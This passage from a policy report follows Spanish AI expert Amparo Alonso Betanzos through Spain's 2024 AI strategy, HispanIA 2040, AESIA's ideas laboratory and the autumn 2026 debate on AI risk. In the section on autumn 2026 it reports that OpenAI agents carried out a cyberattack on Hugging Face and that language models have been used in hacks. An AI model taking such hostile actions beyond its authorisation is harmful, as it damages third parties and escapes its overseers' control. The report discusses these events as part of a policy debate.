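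The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024) sets out the government's aim to reinforce and speed up ENIA and refocus parts of it. The government kept the support for talent, smaller companies and public services, and planned to make existing AI projects more permanent. It replaced ENIA's six axes with three, which contain 23 initiatives. The first axis covers the supercomputers, data centres, language models and skilled people needed to build AI. The second covers the use of AI in government and business, together with cybersecurity. The third covers transparent and responsible AI.

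The main new project was ALIA, a family of language models in Spanish and the country's co-official languages, including Galician. The government wanted the models to be open so that companies could build their own products on them. ENIA already included a smaller version of this plan, with €43.3 million for Spanish texts, models and related tools, but in May 2023 the government was still defining the work. By 2024 generative AI had made language models much more urgent.

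The strategy also gives more prominence to energy use, with a separate set of initiatives on sustainable data centres. These include planning where to build the centres and creating a seal for sustainable AI, similar to the certification scheme in the Green Algorithms Programme. The initiatives moved government policy further towards Alonso Betanzos's field, although rising demand for computing power is enough to explain the change.

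On ethics, the government relied heavily on AESIA. It made the agency's development the only group of initiatives in the third axis and put the agency in charge of supervising and certifying ALIA. This strengthened an institution that had barely started work, but it also made AESIA's independence a more pressing concern, because the agency would now have to judge models that its own ministry was promoting.

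José Luis Escrivá, the minister, wrote in the prologue that the strategy had drawn on discussions with researchers, regulators and other experts, but did not name them. Alonso Betanzos was still on the Advisory Council and could have taken part. La Voz de Galicia's index lists no article by her from 2024, so her columns there don't show what she first thought of the new strategy.

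## New advisory posts and public remarks since 2025

Alonso Betanzos's next work for the government was as one of the experts who worked on HispanIA 2040, a study of how AI could help Spain with its long-term problems. The study looked further ahead than the 2024 AI Strategy, which covered two years. The prime minister's foresight office, the Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia, led the project and a group of 12 experts, according to ESMARTCITY (2025). Pedro Sánchez attended the presentation in Madrid on 20 January 2025.

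CITIC's *HispanIA 2040 Sets Priorities for Ethical and Sustainable AI* (2025) describes Alonso Betanzos as contributing to the drafting, while La Moncloa describes her as a member of the advisory team. Neither source credits her with a particular chapter or proposal.

### What HispanIA 2040 proposed

In Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia's *HispanIA 2040* (2025), the office looked at five challenges: productivity, the welfare state, the environment, security and defence, and inequality. It also set out twelve priority lines of action, which were meant to spread the use of AI, strengthen Spain's ability to develop it and keep its use ethical. The main measures in the executive summary were:

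- On Spain's own capacity, to develop Spanish AI models, add computing power and data infrastructure, train and attract specialists, and fund research in fields such as biotechnology.
- On ethics, to protect privacy, personal data and intellectual property, and make algorithms transparent so that they do not amplify existing biases.
- On sustainability, to monitor AI's environmental footprint in Spain, research green algorithms and build smaller models.
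- On adoption, to give small firms more grants and incentives, and create a data system that regions and public services can share.
- On security, to respond better to cyberattacks and promote an international agreement guaranteeing human control of autonomous weapons.

The sustainability measures, the closest to Alonso Betanzos's research, follow the same lines as the Green Algorithms Programme in ENIA.

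Alongside its analysis, the office set a target of raising the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI from 8.3% to 25% by 2030 and 75% by 2040. It also aimed to raise women's share of information technology jobs from 20% to 30% by 2040. This second goal is modest, and Alonso Betanzos had described the problem to MAPFRE in much starker terms.

On ethics, besides bias and transparency, the office asked which decisions people should refuse to delegate, even to a faster and more efficient machine. Its examples were a court judgment, the diagnosis of a serious illness and a hiring process. It cited a model from Singapore that sets the level of human oversight by the probability and severity of harm. If both are high, a person should control the decision. If only one is high, a person should supervise it, and if both are low, the system can run alone.

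The study's weakest point is its assumption about how much time governments have. In the prologue, Sánchez wrote that artificial general intelligence would probably not arrive this century, which he considered good news because governments still had time to debate and legislate. The office also based its analysis on what AI could already do, which it thought more useful for policy than guessing at future abilities. That approach is sensible for estimating hospital waiting lists but risky for a study with a 15-year horizon. The office listed producing original scientific knowledge among the abilities AI might or might not acquire. Twenty months later, in *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades*, Villarreal (2026) gave the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of why everyone was talking about AI. If governments have less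 time than Sánchez thought, the case for acting early is stronger than the study suggests.

### From the Advisory Council to AESIA's ideas laboratory

According to a La Moncloa document, Alonso Betanzos left the Advisory Council in 2025. It gives no reason for the departure. It still lists Asunción Gómez Pérez as a member, so the council apparently continued.

She kept her seat on the Spanish Research Ethics Committee, which she had joined in 2023 while still on the council. The cabinet approved the committee's rules on 31 January of that year. Under BOE's *Reglamento del Comité Español de Ética de la Investigación* (2023), the committee may not increase public spending and relies on the science ministry for staff and resources. The seat therefore links her again to the ministry behind the 2019 research strategy.

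Her newest post is on the advisory committee of AESIA's ideas laboratory, a think tank on the effects of AI. The agency presented the laboratory in A Coruña on 9 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *AESIA launches its AI Ideas Lab and names AI's legal priorities* (2026). Senén Barro chairs the committee. He directs the AI research centre CiTIUS at the University of Santiago and is a former rector of the university.

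AESIA lists 27 members on its *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA*: nine academics, six people from public bodies, five from business and seven from what the agency calls social agents. The academics include Alonso Betanzos and her A Coruña colleague Verónica Bolón Canedo, who directs a university chair in green algorithms funded by the digital ministry and the clothing company Inditex.

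The table compares the committee's rules, from AESIA's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio* (2026), with those of the Advisory Council.

| | Advisory Council | Ideas laboratory committee |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | The minister, on national AI policy | The laboratory, on its plans and on trends in AI |
| Chair | The minister | An academic |
| Term | Two years, renewable | One year |
| Required meetings | Two a year | One a year |
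| Working groups | The minister creates them and chooses their leaders | The committee's chair creates them, and the committee proposes the experts |
| Reports | Not binding | Not binding |

The committee has more control over its work than the council had, but its advice goes to a think tank instead of a minister. Its functions do not include evaluating the national strategy, which the government had asked the council to do in ENIA, or nominating anyone to AESIA's board. Members can write short analyses on any subject, which could give Alonso Betanzos a more visible role than she had on the council. However, the laboratory's management has the final say on these analyses. The management consists of seven officials, headed by María González Veracruz, who is AESIA's president and the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. A member who wanted to criticise the ministry's projects would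 need their approval.

The membership is broader than the GTIA's. It includes the two largest trade unions, the main employers' confederation and a consumer organisation.

The committee first met after its launch on 30 June 2026, in Madrid. It approved working groups on children and on the labour market, and reviewed the progress of existing groups on women and on disinformation, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Laboratorio de Ideas de la AESIA abre nuevas líneas de trabajo* (2026). The laboratory had also met women's associations, secondary school students, businesses and older people to hear their concerns. The ministry did not say which members had joined which groups, so Alonso Betanzos's contribution is unknown.

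### The Santiago talk

On 7 November 2025 Alonso Betanzos spoke about Spain's AI strategy at a seminar on ethics and AI in Santiago de Compostela. This is the clearest case of her discussing the strategy as a whole in public. The Archdiocese of Santiago organised the seminar for more than two hundred people from business and research.

CITIC's *Amparo Alonso analyses the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) reports that her presentation dealt with governance, knowledge, education and values, but not what she said about each. It also does not specify which strategy she analysed. It was most likely the 2024 AI Strategy, the current one at the time, although she may well have covered ENIA too.

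CITIC did report the conclusions she shared with the other speakers: Barro, Ulises Cortés of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, and Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras, a member of a European Commission expert group on AI. All four wanted AI to centre on people and to balance innovation with responsibility. They said its future depended on robust governance, education that encourages critical thinking, and cooperation between science, law and citizens. Few people in Spanish AI policy would disagree. CITIC reported no judgement from her on the subjects where a critic would have had most to say, the strategy's budget and how well the government had carried it out.

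### Columns and a book chapter

Alonso Betanzos wrote eleven newspaper columns between May 2025 and May 2026, according to La Voz de Galicia's index. The titles cover democracy, energy use, autonomous weapons, education and the direction of research in Galicia. Several are questions, such as "Artificial intelligence... and sustainable?", so they indicate her interests more than her conclusions. One title from March 2026, "Why AI must be feminist", does state a position, which is consistent with her earlier remarks about Amazon's recruitment algorithm and the falling share of women among computing students.

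The same month, her chapter opened Funcas' *Ingeniería de la IA responsable* (2026), a book on responsible AI engineering. The chapter's title translates as "From accuracy to responsibility: new metrics for artificial intelligence". Agreed metrics make it much easier for a supervisor such as AESIA to check a system's fairness or energy use.

### The alarms of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Alonso Betanzos joined a national argument about whether AI was getting out of control. El Español's *¿Es realmente peligrosa la inteligencia artificial?* (16 September 2026) carried the headline quotation "It is not the first time the alarms have gone off". She insisted that society should decide as soon as possible what kind of AI it wants, and said "we cannot let the tech companies manage this".

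El Español's summary does not name the warnings she was answering, but given the timing, she was probably responding to general alarm about AI and not to a single statement. AI agents from OpenAI had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Companies had also announced delays, which Europa Press' *Expertos ante una posible pérdida de control de la IA* (2026) covered that week in an article on a possible loss of control. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown that month, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, as Axios (December 2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*.

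Other Spanish experts were harsher about the companies. Carme Artigas, who was secretary of state for digitalisation and AI when the government launched ENIA, argued in *La IA se ha caído de un guindo* (2026) that the industry had known about its risks for years and spent them avoiding oversight. Three AI experts at a press briefing called talk of extinction a smokescreen for the technology's real and immediate problems, according to Agencia SINC's *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades*. They wanted the law to treat recent hacks by language models as cybercrimes and hold the developers responsible. Ramón López de Mántaras, who had led the GTIA, took part in the briefing. The remarks in El Español's headline and summary do not go as far as the smokescreen argument.

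Alonso Betanzos was due to discuss innovation, ethics, sustainability and regulation at a technology conference in A Coruña on 15 and 16 October, according to Código Cero's *Amparo Alonso (CITIC da UDC) aborda os retos da intelixencia artificial* (2026). On 19 October she opened a series of philosophy talks in Vigo. In an interview that day with the local newspaper, Atlántico, she said people should distinguish AI from Hollywood science fiction, which can make it seem rather out of control, "and it is not".

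She called for "more ethics" to regulate companies' research, prevent biased development and ensure democratic access. Ethics alone cannot compel a company to do anything, but she also described American calls for self-regulation as a danger, so she probably had binding rules in mind. She noted that some people in the United States even wanted to rename AI "superintelligence". President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use that name three weeks earlier, as Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explained in *What's In A Name?*

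She then distinguished three models of development: in China the government controls AI, in the United States large companies close to Trump control it, and in Europe small companies work with a concern for ethical regulation. She had made a similar comparison when speaking to MAPFRE about five years earlier, but had talked mainly about investment rather than control. Spain does not fit the European model perfectly, since the state backs the ALIA models.

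Her view of privacy had also become more qualified. She had stressed to MAPFRE that Europeans believe data belong to citizens. In Vigo she again praised European law for protecting privacy, but added that young people attach a different importance to exposing their lives online and that controlling personal data is partly each person's responsibility. She still considered the benefits of AI "enormous", citing medicine, where she said it had made diagnosis predictive, preventive, participatory and personalised.

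### The case for taking the warnings more seriously

Some of the people closest to the technology think the extreme risks are real and near. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. On this view, the danger comes from the systems companies will build next, so the low risk of current models is little reassurance.

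This seriously challenges the idea that the alarm is familiar or comes from films. Earlier alarms concerned much weaker systems, and the attack on Hugging Face was a real event. Coxon's warning is also hard to dismiss as marketing, since he left the company and criticised it. But Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and nobody has a record of past cases to calculate such a probability from.

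The two sides agree more about regulation than about risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. Alonso Betanzos also wants limits on what companies decide for themselves. They disagree mainly about what the rules should be for. Rules against bias and misuse of data apply mostly to systems already in use, whereas people worried about extinction want the state to intervene before a company finishes training a model.

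### AESIA and Spanish law in 2026

AESIA's director took a position close to Alonso Betanzos's. On 20 September 2026 he denied that AI was out of control and called for more transparency and responsibility, according to Europa Press' *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (2026). His view matters more in practice because he runs the regulator.

In March 2025 the cabinet approved a draft bill on AI governance that would set penalties and divide supervision between AESIA and other authorities. It is unclear how far the bill has progressed since. In June 2026 González Veracruz credited the government with securing a European ban on sexual deepfakes and regulating children's access to digital platforms.
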